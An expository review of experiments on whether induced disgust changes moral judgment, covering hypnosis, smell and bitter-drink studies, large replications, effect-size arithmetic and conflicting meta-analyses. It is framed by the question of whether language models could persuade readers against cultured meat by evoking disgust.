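# Can Language Models Persuade by Evoking Disgust and Other Visceral Emotions?

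## Disgust, persuasion and how effects are measured

Emotional persuasion means trying to change what people think or do by making them feel fear, guilt, outrage, disgust or another emotion. Advertisers and political campaigns have long used it, and psychologists have tested how well it works for decades. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write such messages on the subject and in the tone a user requests. Researchers who work on moral opinion have studied disgust more than the other emotions.

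Cultured meat offers a concrete case. Producers grow it from animal muscle cells, without raising or slaughtering an animal, and in the United States it is a live political issue. By October 2026 a federal appeals court had upheld Florida's ban on it, according to Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026). Suppose a user asks a language model for a text in favour of such a ban. The model can list risks: uncertain effects on health, high cost, lost income for ranchers. Or it can describe the product as grey flesh rotting in a contaminated vat. For the repulsive description to work as intended, three things have to happen:

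1. The text makes the reader feel disgust.
2. The disgust changes the reader's judgment of cultured meat, or of the ban.
3. The changed judgment lasts, or leads to some action such as a vote or a refusal to buy.

Any step in the chain can fail. A reader may find the description revolting and still think the ban is foolish, or may support the ban at first and forget about it within days. The text can also persuade without relying on disgust. For example, "contaminated" is a claim about food safety, and a reader who believes it has a reason to favour a ban whatever they feel. An experiment that only measures opinions before and after reading cannot distinguish the effect of disgust from the effect of the factual claims. It also needs a manipulation check, which measures whether the text produced the intended feeling, and some way of holding the factual claims constant.

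Cultured meat should be an easy target for this kind of writing, since many people already find it disgusting. In *Would you eat a burger made in a petri dish?*, Rosenfeld and Tomiyama (2022) gave 398 people, most of them British, a neutral three-sentence description of cultured meat. Afterwards, 35% of the meat-eaters and 55% of the vegetarians agreed that it was too disgusting for them to try. Rosenfeld and Tomiyama acknowledge that the question doesn't separate disgust from unwillingness to eat cultured meat, so someone who agrees may simply not want to eat it.

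The cause of the disgust is harder to establish. In a second survey, Rosenfeld and Tomiyama found that people who thought cultured meat was unnatural were also much more disgusted by it, and they treated the perceived unnaturalness as a source of the disgust. In *What does it mean to say that cultured meat is unnatural?*, Wilks, Hornsey and Bloom (2021) surveyed 904 people and found a similar association, but they interpreted it as disgust and fear leading people to call the product unnatural. Surveys of this kind cannot show which interpretation is right.

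### What disgust is and where it may come from

Disgust is an emotion that motivates withdrawal, often with nausea. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) lists the triggers on which researchers broadly agree: excrement and other bodily products, dirt, rotting matter, some animals (including rats and insects) and some kinds of sexual behaviour. *A Perspective on Disgust* (Rozin and Fallon, 1987) defines disgust more narrowly, as revulsion at the prospect of taking an offensive object into the mouth. It also describes contamination, in which a disgusting object that touches good food even briefly tends to make the food inedible. People refuse food that has touched a sterilized insect, although it is safe to eat.

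Psychologists disagree about the origin of disgust. On the oral-rejection account, it grew out of distaste. Newborn babies respond to bitterness, a sign of plant poisons, with a gape that helps expel whatever is in the mouth, and rats do something similar. Humans later extended this response to faeces, insects and wounds, and eventually to people who behave immorally. On the pathogen-avoidance account, disgust evolved separately from distaste, as a defence against infectious disease, and responds to cues that germs are probably present. It spreads to moral matters by association. Necrophilia, for example, revolts people because it makes them think of contact with a diseased corpse, even when no such contact takes place. In one variant of this account, disgust later came to help coordinate punishment within a group, so that the feeling itself served as a sign that an act is wrong.

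The pathogen-avoidance account suggests that writing can provoke disgust, because merely thinking of a trigger is enough to set off the response. But both accounts also give reason to expect smells to provoke stronger disgust than pictures or descriptions do.

### Emotion and reason in moral judgment

Researchers who wanted to know whether emotion drives moral judgment chose disgust because people can feel it, at a blocked drain for example, without thinking that anybody has done wrong. Landy and Goodwin call disgust "pre-normative", meaning that it can arise without any moral violation. Anger is harder to interpret because people usually feel it when they think somebody has done wrong. If angry people then judge an offence harshly, the harshness may come from the emotion or from that thought. If disgust made people judge more harshly, that would be cleaner evidence that feeling by itself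 influences moral judgment.

The theory in question was the social intuitionist model, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed in 2001. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) opens with a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They then look for reasons, find that the details of the story rule each one out, and keep their verdict anyway. Haidt argues that they feel "a quick flash of revulsion" and know intuitively that the act is wrong, then reason afterwards to defend that verdict, as a lawyer defends a client. The model also covers persuasion. Haidt thinks moral arguments seldom change anyone's mind, and that when they do, they work by triggering a new intuition in the listener rather than by their logic.

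Rationalists hold that people reach moral judgments mainly by reasoning about harm, rights and fairness. Lawrence Kohlberg, who dominated the field before Haidt, thought that people take emotion into account but decide by reasoning. Later rationalists ran experiments. In one that Landy and Goodwin describe, Edward Royzman and colleagues gave people dilemmas in which a character could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. Participants' beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted their verdicts better than the balance between their disgust and sympathy, which should predict the verdict if the strongest feeling decides. If the rationalists are right, a model should turn readers against cultured meat most effectively by changing what they believe about its consequences.

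The two positions are harder to separate by experiment than they look. Haidt can accept that a list of risks persuades people, since a risk may also trigger an intuition. He also insists that intuition is a form of cognition and need not be a strong emotion, so his model could survive even if disgust turned out to have no influence on moral judgment. That finding would weaken the bolder claim that bodily feelings change people's moral judgments. The debate continues, and the review article *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025) offers several ways of reconciling the conflicting findings.

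### Three hypotheses about disgust

Pizarro, Inbar and Helion (2011), in *On Disgust and Moral Judgment*, pointed out that researchers had been confusing three different causal claims. Landy and Goodwin gave them the names used below.

There is decent evidence for the *elicitation hypothesis*, the claim that moral violations cause disgust. People who have just read about a violation more often complete the fragment REVOL_ING as "revolting", and people who receive an unfair offer in a bargaining game move the facial muscles typical of disgust. But in everyday English "disgusted" often means angry, and the facial expression may be a deliberate signal of disapproval. *Is Moral Disgust Socially Learned?* (2023) suggests that children up to the age of eight use the word for moral offences only as a metaphor, if at all. Even if the hypothesis is true, it is of limited use for persuasion, because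 it describes how a judgment causes a feeling. For example, a reader may feel sick at the thought of cultured meat because they already condemn it.

A persuader needs disgust to influence moral judgments, rather than only result from them. According to the *amplification hypothesis*, feeling disgust makes people judge a wrong act more harshly, so disgust would turn a reader's mild moral qualms about cultured meat into serious ones. Pizarro and colleagues noted that most experiments on this hypothesis asked only about moral offences, so these could not show whether disgust affects moral judgment in particular or makes people more negative about everything, including a stranger's looks or job performance.

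The *moralization hypothesis* makes the strongest claim, that disgust alone can make a neutral act seem wrong. If it held, a model could give a reader moral objections to cultured meat by evoking disgust, even if the reader had none before. Pizarro and colleagues knew of only two experiments that supported the hypothesis. They also objected that most people find eating pig brains and picking one's nose in private disgusting but not immoral. In reply, they suggested that disgust may moralize only behaviour that people already frown on for other reasons, such as smoking. Cultured meat might qualify, since many people already regard it with suspicion.

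Comparing squeamish people with unsqueamish ones can't settle any of this. People who score high on questionnaires measuring *disgust sensitivity*, how easily a person is disgusted in general, tend to be harsher moral judges, but the harshness may come first. As Landy and Goodwin observe, people often encounter dog mess or body odour because someone else has broken a hygiene rule, and those who are strict about rules may notice such things more and so feel disgust more often.

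Experimenters therefore produce the disgust themselves, in one of two ways. *Incidental disgust* comes from a source unrelated to the matter being judged, such as a bad smell in the room. *Integral disgust* is directed at the matter itself, as when people read a repulsive description of cultured meat before answering a question about it. Incidental disgust gives the cleaner test, because a smell carries no information about the matter being judged, but it is unlike what a persuader does. A language model cannot make a room smell, and nearly all the disgust it could cause would be integral, with the feeling and the factual claim coming from the same sentence.

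### How to read an effect size

Experiments on these questions use many different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit. The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average:

d = (average of treated group − average of control group) / standard deviation

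In another experiment, Rosenfeld and Tomiyama randomly assigned 299 meat-eaters to read either the neutral description of cultured meat or one of equal length that called it "100% pure animal flesh". On a scale from 1 to 7, average disgust was 3.52 after the neutral text and 3.03 after the other. The standard deviation was about 1.9, so the difference of 0.49 points gives a d of 0.26. Changing two sentences had lowered reported disgust by about a quarter of a standard deviation, apparently because meat-eaters like being told that cultured meat is real meat. Among 300 vegetarians, the same text raised disgust slightly (d = 0.12), but the difference was small enough to be chance.

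By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Many articles instead report *g*, which is *d* corrected for small samples. The two are nearly identical when each group has fifty or more people.

Studies of political persuasion usually report effects in percentage points, meaning the shift in average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Multiplying d by the standard deviation of the answers converts it to these points. Landy and Goodwin found an average d of 0.11 across 50 experiments on incidental disgust and moral judgment, before correcting for missing studies. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, that d equals about 2.75 points. On a more divisive issue, with a standard deviation of 35, it would be nearly 4 points.

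Small effects require large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d, at the usual 5% significance threshold, a researcher comparing two groups needs roughly

n per group = 15.7 / d²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold for 80% of experiments to reach it. A medium effect of d = 0.5 requires 63 people per group. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. For d = 0.11, the rule gives about 1,300 per group, and Landy and Goodwin calculated 1,299.

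The collected studies averaged about 100 participants each. With 50 people in each of two groups, an experiment has less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.11, and its result is significant only if the observed d is at least about 0.4. Any significant result would therefore exaggerate a true effect of 0.11 more than threefold. Publication bias, the distortion that arises when journals publish positive results more often than null ones, is thus especially damaging in research on small effects. One remedy is direct replication, in which researchers repeat an experiment with the same procedure, preferably on many more people. Some of the best-known disgust results did not replicate.

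## Experiments that induce unrelated disgust before a moral judgment

### Hypnosis

Hypnosis can make people feel disgust without altering any fact about the act they are judging. In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) recruited 64 people who were easy to hypnotize and told them, under hypnosis, to feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read a particular word. The word was "take" for half of the groups and "often" for the other half. Participants were also told to forget the instruction until they received a cue.

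Once out of hypnosis, they read six stories in which second cousins have a sexual relationship, a man eats his dead dog, a congressman accepts bribes, a lawyer looks for clients in a hospital emergency room, a man shoplifts, and a student steals library books. Each story had two versions with the same meaning. For example, the congressman "will take bribes from" the tobacco lobby in one version and "is often bribed by" it in the other. Every participant read three stories that contained their own trigger word and three that did not, then rated how disgusting and how wrong each act was on a scale from 0 to 100.

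Wheatley and Haidt analysed only the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction. The trigger word raised their average disgust rating from 43.1 to 68.0 and their average wrongness rating from 64.7 to 73.9, and both differences were statistically significant. As a rough manipulation check, assistants then offered cookies, asking, "Would you like to take a cookie?" People whose trigger word was "take" took about half as many as the others.

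In a second experiment, with 63 of the original 94 participants remaining, the effect on wrongness ratings was smaller. The average rose from 69.6 to 73.4, which was significant on one statistical test but not on another. The experiment became famous for a story about Dan, a student council representative who does nothing wrong. He picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. Participants who read the story without their trigger word rated his behaviour 2.7 for wrongness on average, and those who read it with the word rated it 14.0. Some in the second group searched for a justification, and one wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something". Philosophers and psychologists took these results as evidence for the moralization hypothesis, that disgust alone can make a neutral act seem wrong.

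The philosopher Joshua May thinks they concluded too much from it. In *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?*, May (2014) points out that a rating of 14 out of 100 is still close to "not at all morally wrong". From an earlier manuscript of their article, May worked out that about a fifth of the participants had rated Dan above 15, and only two above 65. Across both experiments, the trigger word made a significant difference to wrongness ratings in only three of the thirteen comparisons between versions of a single story. May grants that with so few participants, the experiments could easily have missed real differences. But even at face value, the ratings show people becoming somewhat more severe, with hardly anyone changing their verdict. A persuader could use such an effect only on readers who were already close to condemning the thing in question.

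### A bad smell, a dirty desk, a memory and a film

Most people are not highly hypnotizable, so Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment*, tried four sources of disgust more ordinary than hypnosis. In the first experiment, they sprayed "fart spray" near participants who were filling in a questionnaire about four acts, including sex between first cousins and the release of a documentary against the wishes of immigrants who hadn't known they were being filmed. On a seven-point scale where lower numbers meant harsher judgments, the average rating was 3.75 without the smell, 3.15 with a faint smell and 3.18 with a strong one.

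The smell made people's moral judgments harsher, but a strong smell had no more effect than a faint one. This result fits poorly with the simplest form of the amplification hypothesis, which predicts that more disgust brings more condemnation. One possible explanation is that people recognize a strong smell as the source of their discomfort and discount that feeling when they judge.

In the other three experiments, participants worked at a sticky desk with old food on it, recalled a physically disgusting experience, or watched a scene from the film *Trainspotting* with a revolting toilet. Disgust made judgments harsher only among people with high "private body consciousness", who agree with statements such as "I am quick to sense the hunger contractions of my stomach". The film experiment also tested sadness, which did not affect judgments in the same way. Schnall and colleagues concluded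 that gut feelings, and disgust in particular, matter to moral judgment.

May compares these results with an experiment on typefaces. In 2009 Laham, Alter and Goodwin asked people to judge six stories. Half of the participants read the first three in a hard-to-read typeface and the rest in an easy one, and the other half had the easy typeface first. On average, participants rated the wrongness of the fourth story, where the typeface changed, at 7.54 out of 10 when the text became easier to read and 8.70 when it became harder. A font and a foul smell seem to shift moral ratings by similar amounts. The comparison is rough, because it uses points on different scales and ignores how widely the answers varied, but it suggests that an effect of this size is weak support for a theory that bases morality on disgust.

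### The bitter drink

The largest effect came from an experiment that used taste. In 2011 Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people a shot of water, sweet berry punch or Swedish Bitters, a herbal digestive that most people find revolting, and had them judge the six stories from Wheatley and Haidt's first experiment. The researchers excluded three people who had guessed the hypothesis, which left 15 in the bitter group, 18 in the sweet group and 21 in the water group. The bitter group judged much more harshly than the water group (d = 1.09) and the sweet group (d = 1.22), and the effect seemed to occur mainly among political conservatives.

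Under the sample-size rule n = 15.7 / d², where n is the number of people in each group, two groups of 15 have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 1.02, and two groups of 21 have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.86. For a comparison of 15 people with 21, the effect would need to be about 0.95. An experiment of this size could therefore reliably detect only a very large effect. The observed d also had to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the result could reflect a very large true effect or a much smaller one exaggerated by chance, and only a replication could distinguish the two.

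*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) combined eleven such repetitions from universities in the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, with 1,137 participants. Students ran the experiments under faculty supervision. Each team registered its plan in advance and sent in a video of a mock session, which outside reviewers checked against the protocol. The teams used the original six stories. They told participants the research was about arm movements, had them swallow one dose of the drink "as if drinking a shot" before the first three stories and another before the last three, and asked them afterwards what they thought of it.

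The bitters disgusted participants, averaging 5.84 on a seven-point disgust scale, compared with 1.95 for the sweet drink and 1.36 for water. The moral ratings barely differed, averaging 70.7 out of 100 after bitters, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink. The table shows the pooled estimates beside the original effects, which Ghelfi and colleagues recalculated as g.

| Comparison | Original g | Pooled g in the replications | 95% interval |
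|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter against water, everyone | 1.12 | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.26 |
| Bitter against sweet, everyone | 1.28 | −0.05 | −0.19 to 0.09 |
| Bitter against water, conservatives | 2.63 | 0.21 | −0.58 to 1.00 |
| Bitter against sweet, conservatives | 2.11 | −0.46 | −1.08 to 0.15 |
| Bitter against water, liberals | 0.67 | 0.02 | −0.28 to 0.33 |
| Bitter against sweet, liberals | 0.94 | −0.11 | −0.30 to 0.09 |

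All six intervals contain zero. For the whole sample, Ghelfi and colleagues could also rule out effects larger than 0.30 in either direction. The estimate from the comparison with water was significantly smaller than 0.53, the effect that the original experiment would have had a one-in-three chance of detecting. The estimates for conservatives are much less informative because they are based on only 142 people.

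A null result can mean that there is no effect or that there are too few data to detect one, so Ghelfi and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. They ran four kinds of test on each of the eleven studies. In most studies, three of the four favoured the hypothesis of no effect, or of an effect unlike the original one. The remaining test gave more support to an effect of the bitter drink, but it pooled each replication with the original data, so the huge effect found in 2011 increased that support.

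One analysis by Ghelfi and colleagues points the other way. They fitted a mixed model, which uses data from individual participants instead of study averages and allows for differences between laboratories. The coefficient for bitter against water was 3.3 points out of 100 and statistically significant, while the coefficient for bitter against sweet was −2.0 and not significant. If disgust were responsible, the bitters should also have produced harsher judgments than the sweet drink, which hardly anyone found disgusting. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that drinking anything with a flavour might raise the ratings. The model's arithmetic supports this, because given how they coded the three groups, the coefficient of 3.3 is twice the distance by which the water drinkers fell below the average of all three. The result to explain is therefore that people were slightly lenient after water.

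The measure was also poor. Responses to the six stories were not very consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, an index of consistency that runs up to 1, was 0.50), and noisy measurement shrinks standardized effects. However, it would not shrink an effect from 1.1 to 0.1, and Eskine and colleagues had used the same stories. The replication cannot exclude a very small effect. Its interval reaches 0.26, well above the average d of 0.11 that Landy and Goodwin found across the literature.

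### Larger experiments with other kinds of disgust

Large experiments on forms of disgust other than taste have turned out much the same. In *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, Johnson, Wortman and colleagues (2016) tested two large samples, 1,412 people in total, and found no direct effect of disgust on the severity of moral judgments. People who scored high on private body consciousness, the trait on which three of Schnall's four results depended, reacted no differently from anyone else. In the second sample, how readily people could access their own mood made no difference either. Even a comparison of two groups of 706 people can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.15 or more, so this result too is strong evidence against the big early effects but weak evidence against a tiny one.

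Jylkkä and colleagues (2020), in *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions*, returned to the question raised by the story about Dan. They gave 87 people morally neutral scenarios, and then another 510 people a mixture of neutral and wrong ones. Disgust did not make people judge either kind more harshly. Their Bayesian analyses provided substantial evidence that incidental disgust has no effect on moral ratings, which counts against both the moralization and amplification hypotheses.

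A Japanese replication found almost no effect of disgust on moral judgment. In 2014 Sato and Sugiura had reported an effect of d = 0.88 from 78 students, some of whom wrote about a disgusting experience before making moral judgments. Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023), in *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, repeated the procedure online with 498 adults. Half of them spent six minutes typing out a memory of something that had made them want to vomit, such as a filthy bathroom, while the others described the previous day at home. All of them then judged sixteen actions, ranging from replacing the walnuts in a brownie recipe with macadamia nuts to pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. The effects of recalling disgust on judgments of the four categories of action were between −0.05 and 0.03.

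But the people who had spent six minutes writing about their own worst memories of vomit and filth did not report more disgust than the control group. They averaged 3.72 on a seven-point scale, against 3.87 for the controls. Like Sato and Sugiura, Matsuo and colleagues asked about mood before the writing task and not again until after the sixteen judgments, so either the writing never produced much disgust or the feeling had gone by the end of the short survey. Their experiment therefore cannot show how disgust affects moral judgment. It is more useful as a warning that emotional persuasion may fail at the first step, when words have to produce the feeling.

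There is less research on how disgust affects behaviour than on how it affects judgment. Winterich, Mittal and Morales reported in 2014 that disgust makes people behave more unethically. Kugler, Noussair and Hatch (2020), in *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, repeated three of their experiments with 1,239 participants, using three ways of inducing disgust and three measures of unethical behaviour, and found no effect in any of them. These experiments measured misconduct rather than harsh judgment, so they don't directly test the amplification hypothesis, but they undermine one of the findings that had suggested incidental disgust strongly influences moral life in general.

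Some new experiments are as small as the old ones. In *Scents of right and wrong*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 36 Chinese undergraduates judge the same six acts on three occasions, with an open bottle of fishy essence, strawberry essence or plain water in front of them. Of the 36 students, 28 said that the fishy smell disgusted them. Compared with water, it made almost no difference to their judgments of cruelty (d = 0.12) or of impure acts such as drinking urine (d = 0.10). The only significant difference was between fish and strawberry in judgments of cruelty, and the strawberry smell may have contributed more to it than the fishy one.

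Li and colleagues also tested 93 preschool children. Four-year-olds judged more harshly with the fishy smell than with water, but three-year-olds and five-year-olds did not. The researchers interpret this as a stage of development, but there were 28 four-year-olds, and chance is at least as good an explanation.

### Have the experiments missed the right conditions?

Some researchers still defend the effect. The University of Cambridge's *Emotions and Morality*, a page about the work of Simone Schnall's laboratory, says that other researchers have replicated and extended the 2008 findings. Schnall and her co-authors argued in 2015 that taste is an especially potent source of disgust, and that disgust influences people most when they do not connect the feeling with its source. If so, averaging across all participants would hide a real effect on some of them.

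The bitter-drink replications supply the best evidence for this view. Among participants who guessed none of the hypothesis, those who drank bitters gave an average wrongness rating of 72.4 and those who drank water 67.9, a significant difference. Among those who guessed at least part of it, the order was reversed, as expected if people correct for a feeling once they know its source. Yet the unsuspecting participants who had the sweet drink averaged 72.2, practically the same as the bitter group. Ghelfi and colleagues add that they asked about the purpose of the study after the questions about the drink, which may have revealed the hypothesis to people who had suspected nothing while they were judging.

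Political orientation is another candidate. Brooklyn College's *a matter of taste* describes a follow-up in which Eskine asked people to suppress their reaction to the taste and judge deliberately. The drinks then influenced only conservatives. In the replications, conservatives did not differ significantly from liberals, but there were too few conservatives to settle the matter. Matsuo and colleagues list other proposals, including religiosity, a preference for structure, and level of construal, which is how abstractly a person thinks about something. People tend to think more abstractly about things that are psychologically distant, so an act that seems remote might evoke a different response from one that seems close.

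Such a long list of moderators should make readers cautious, because some may look significant by chance. If a researcher tests ten moderators that have no effect, the chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Small experiments make the problem worse, since testing a moderator splits the sample into even smaller groups. A moderator is credible when researchers predict it in advance and find it again in new data. Private body consciousness, which had the strongest initial support, failed that test. However, detecting a difference between two effects takes a larger sample than detecting either effect, so few replications have been large enough to rule out a modest moderating effect.

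Some defenders blame the stories. This argument arose over a related claim, that feeling clean makes people more lenient, which Schnall, Benton and Harvey reported in 2008 from experiments with 40 and 43 people. *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?* reports that a replication with 208 and 126 people found no effect. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* points out that 41% of the answers in the replication were at the top of the scale, compared with 28% in the original, which leaves less room for any treatment to make a difference. This is a reasonable objection to that replication, but a weaker one to the bitter-drink project, where ratings averaged about 70 out of 100.

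The disgust in these experiments was probably not too weak to affect moral judgments. Participants who drank bitters rated them close to the top of the disgust scale, and the strong smell in Schnall's first experiment had no more effect than the faint one. *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji et al., 2016) used a very strong treatment. Participants made moral judgments with one hand in imitation vomit, so the feeling had no time to fade. In the paper's first study, a different group, with one hand in ice water, made the harshest judgments. If discomfort can affect moral judgments as much as disgust does, or more, some of the early results may reflect a bad mood rather than disgust in particular.

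### Taking the nausea away

Another kind of experiment uses acts that are already disgusting and tries to weaken the feeling. Tracy, Steckler and Heltzel (2019) gave participants capsules of either ginger powder, which reduces nausea, or sugar 40 minutes before a set of moral questions. Neither the participants nor the assistants knew who had received which. If nausea contributes to moral condemnation, people who have taken ginger should judge the acts less harshly.

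Jessica Tracy, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that ginger made people more lenient about urinating in a swimming pool, eating fully sanitized faeces, and buying an inflatable sex doll that resembles one's receptionist. Ginger did not change their judgments of graver offences against purity, such as cooking the family dog, or of offences without a bodily element, such as drunk driving and failing to tip a waiter. Tracy's explanation is that people rely on how their stomachs feel when an act disgusts them and they have no firm opinion about whether it is wrong.

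This design has an advantage over using smells and drinks. The disgust comes from the act being judged, as it would with a repulsive description of cultured meat, and everyone reads the same wording, so a difference between the two groups cannot come from the facts presented. But the effect appeared in only one of several categories of offence, and effects like this have often disappeared when other laboratories tested them in larger samples. The finding needs a replication as large as the bitter-drink project. If it replicates, the people most easily influenced by disgust would be those who feel queasy about something and are still undecided, which is how many people feel about cultured meat.

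## Why two meta-analyses of disgust and moral judgment disagree

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Two teams have done this for disgust and moral judgment, with very different results. Landy and Goodwin (2015) put the effect of incidental disgust at d = 0.11, or −0.01 after a correction for publication bias. Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, found g = 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.49. In his 2025–26 lecture notes, *Moral Intuitions and Emotions*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill writes that he isn't sure why the findings differ so much, although he thinks Landy and Goodwin are roughly on the right track. Much of the gap comes from differences in which studies each team included.

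### Which studies each team counted

Landy and Goodwin searched four databases for experiments that induced disgust from a source that seemed unrelated to the moral question and then measured a moral judgment or a morally relevant action, such as punishing another player in an economic game. They also asked researchers who had published such experiments for unpublished data and posted requests on the mailing lists of four academic societies. They ended up with 50 experiments on the amplification hypothesis, 19 of them unpublished. They left out experiments that compared only clean and neutral conditions, because washing their hands changes how clean people feel but doesn't necessarily change how disgusted they are.

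Salvo and colleagues searched three databases up to October 2021 and accepted only peer-reviewed articles in English. Their review was otherwise broader. Their search terms included "wash", "clean" and "dirt", and their outcomes included religiosity, political orientation, attitudes to other groups, volunteering and guilt. They also accepted correlational studies, mostly of disgust sensitivity. The review covered 101 studies with 18,180 participants in total, and 49 of the studies were correlational.

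The teams also handled control groups differently. When an experiment had several, Landy and Goodwin combined them, while Salvo and colleagues used the most neutral one. In the *Trainspotting* experiment, for example, Landy and Goodwin compared the disgusted participants with the sad and neutral groups combined. A comparison with the neutral group alone would also include any effect of simply being upset.

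When participants in a study judged several kinds of offence, Landy and Goodwin averaged the results. Salvo and colleagues used only one kind, choosing offences against authority where they could, because Mancini's theory ties disgust more to broken rules than to harm done to others. They had a good reason to avoid offences against purity, which are often disgusting in themselves. But if Mancini's theory is even partly right, choosing the judgments for which it predicts a larger effect will tend to raise the average effect.

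### From 0.40 towards 0.11

The figure of 0.40 mixes two different quantities. In 40 of the studies, with 11,148 participants, Salvo and colleagues looked at disgust sensitivity, the stable trait, and found g = 0.54. In the other 61, with 7,032 participants, they looked at "state" disgust, the momentary feeling, and found g = 0.30. The trait studies mostly report a correlation, r, which meta-analysts convert with the formula

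d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

*Specificity Versus Generality*, a much larger meta-analysis by Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) with 72,443 participants, found an average correlation of 0.23 between disgust sensitivity and moral judgment, equivalent to a d of 0.47. The association is therefore well established, but Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* warns against treating trait and momentary emotions as interchangeable, since there is very little evidence that they have comparable effects on moral judgment. For a persuader, who evokes momentary disgust, the relevant figure is at most 0.30.

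If 49 of the 101 studies were correlational, only 52 were not, so at least nine of the 61 state studies must have been correlational rather than experimental. These may include the articles on worry about COVID-19 and on air pollution that appear in the full list.

The list also lacks several large experiments that found no effect. Neither the bibliography nor the forest plot, which shows every included study's result, includes the eleven bitter-drink replications by Ghelfi and colleagues, the two large samples of Johnson and colleagues from 2016, or the two experiments by Jylkkä and colleagues. Together these had 3,146 participants, nearly half as many as all the state studies combined. All three articles were published before the search ended and have both "disgust" and "moral" in their titles. *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, which reports the imitation-vomit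 experiments, is also missing.

The meta-analysis by Salvo and colleagues also does not include some older experiments that Landy and Goodwin included. Three articles from 2012 and 2013, by Cameron, Cheng, Ugazio and their co-authors, contain six of these experiments, with effects between −0.10 and 0.10. A fourth missing article, by Harlé and Sanfey, reported a larger effect of 0.46. Salvo and colleagues do not discuss these omissions.

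By a rough calculation, the omissions account for part of the gap, but less than the trait studies do. When results vary as widely as these do, a meta-analysis gives nearly equal weight to every study. If the fifteen studies by Ghelfi, Johnson and Jylkkä had an average effect of zero, adding them and the seven older studies, at the values Landy and Goodwin list, would lower the average for state disgust from 0.30 to about 0.23.

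The remaining effect is close to the 0.17 that Landy and Goodwin found for published experiments alone. Their unpublished experiments averaged 0.03, which brought the overall average down to 0.11. The difference between 0.17 and 0.03 was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.09). The rest of the disagreement is therefore largely about whether 0.17 is a real effect or a product of publication bias.

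### Could publication bias produce an effect of this size?

Suppose disgust has no effect at all on moral judgment, and many laboratories each compare 20 disgusted people with 20 controls. The standard error of d is then about √(2/20) = 0.316. By chance, 2.5% of the laboratories will get a significant result in the expected direction, which requires a d above 1.96 × 0.316 = 0.62. If journals publish only those results, the average published effect is

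0.316 × φ(1.96) / 0.025 ≈ 0.74

where φ(1.96) = 0.058 is the height of the normal curve at the significance threshold. Anyone reading the journals would find a fairly large effect and no failures. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2014), in *p-Curve and Effect Size*, warn of the same distortion.

The example is extreme, because journals did publish some null results on disgust. But it shows a sign of publication bias, which is that small studies report larger effects than big ones. With 100 people per group, the same filter would produce an average effect of 0.33, and with 500 per group it would be 0.15.

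Researchers look for this pattern in a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its standard error. Without bias, the small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. Egger's test measures how lopsided the plot is by fitting, in effect, the line

effect = b + a × standard error

where *a* should be near zero if the plot is symmetrical. For their published experiments, Landy and Goodwin found a = 1.15 (p = 0.003). On that line, an experiment with 20 people per group would report an effect about 0.36 larger than a very big experiment would. Salvo and colleagues found a = 0.14 (p = 0.85), and a second test, based on ranks, gave no sign of bias either. After they removed outliers, the rank test came closer to significance (p = 0.08).

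These tests are weak when the true effects differ widely between studies, as they do here. Salvo and colleagues report an I² of 90%, so sampling error accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in results. For Landy and Goodwin's experiments, I² is about 66%. The 90% figure and the interval around 0.40 together imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.46. If they are normally distributed, 95% of them lie between about −0.5 and 1.3, and nearly a fifth are below zero. This much scatter makes it hard to detect a moderate exaggeration in the small studies.

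Combining trait and state studies can also hide publication bias. The trait studies tended to find larger effects, and they averaged 279 participants, compared with 115 for the state studies. Publication bias usually produces the opposite pattern, with larger effects in smaller studies. If the effects in the small state experiments were inflated, the large trait studies could add points to the same side of the funnel plot and make it look symmetrical. A separate test of the state studies would avoid this problem, but the article doesn't report one.

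Landy and Goodwin's own correction has weaknesses too. They used trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies to the sparse side of the funnel until it is symmetrical, then recalculates the average. It added ten studies and produced the average of −0.01. They seem to have applied it to the published experiments, so it corrects the 0.17, not the 0.11.

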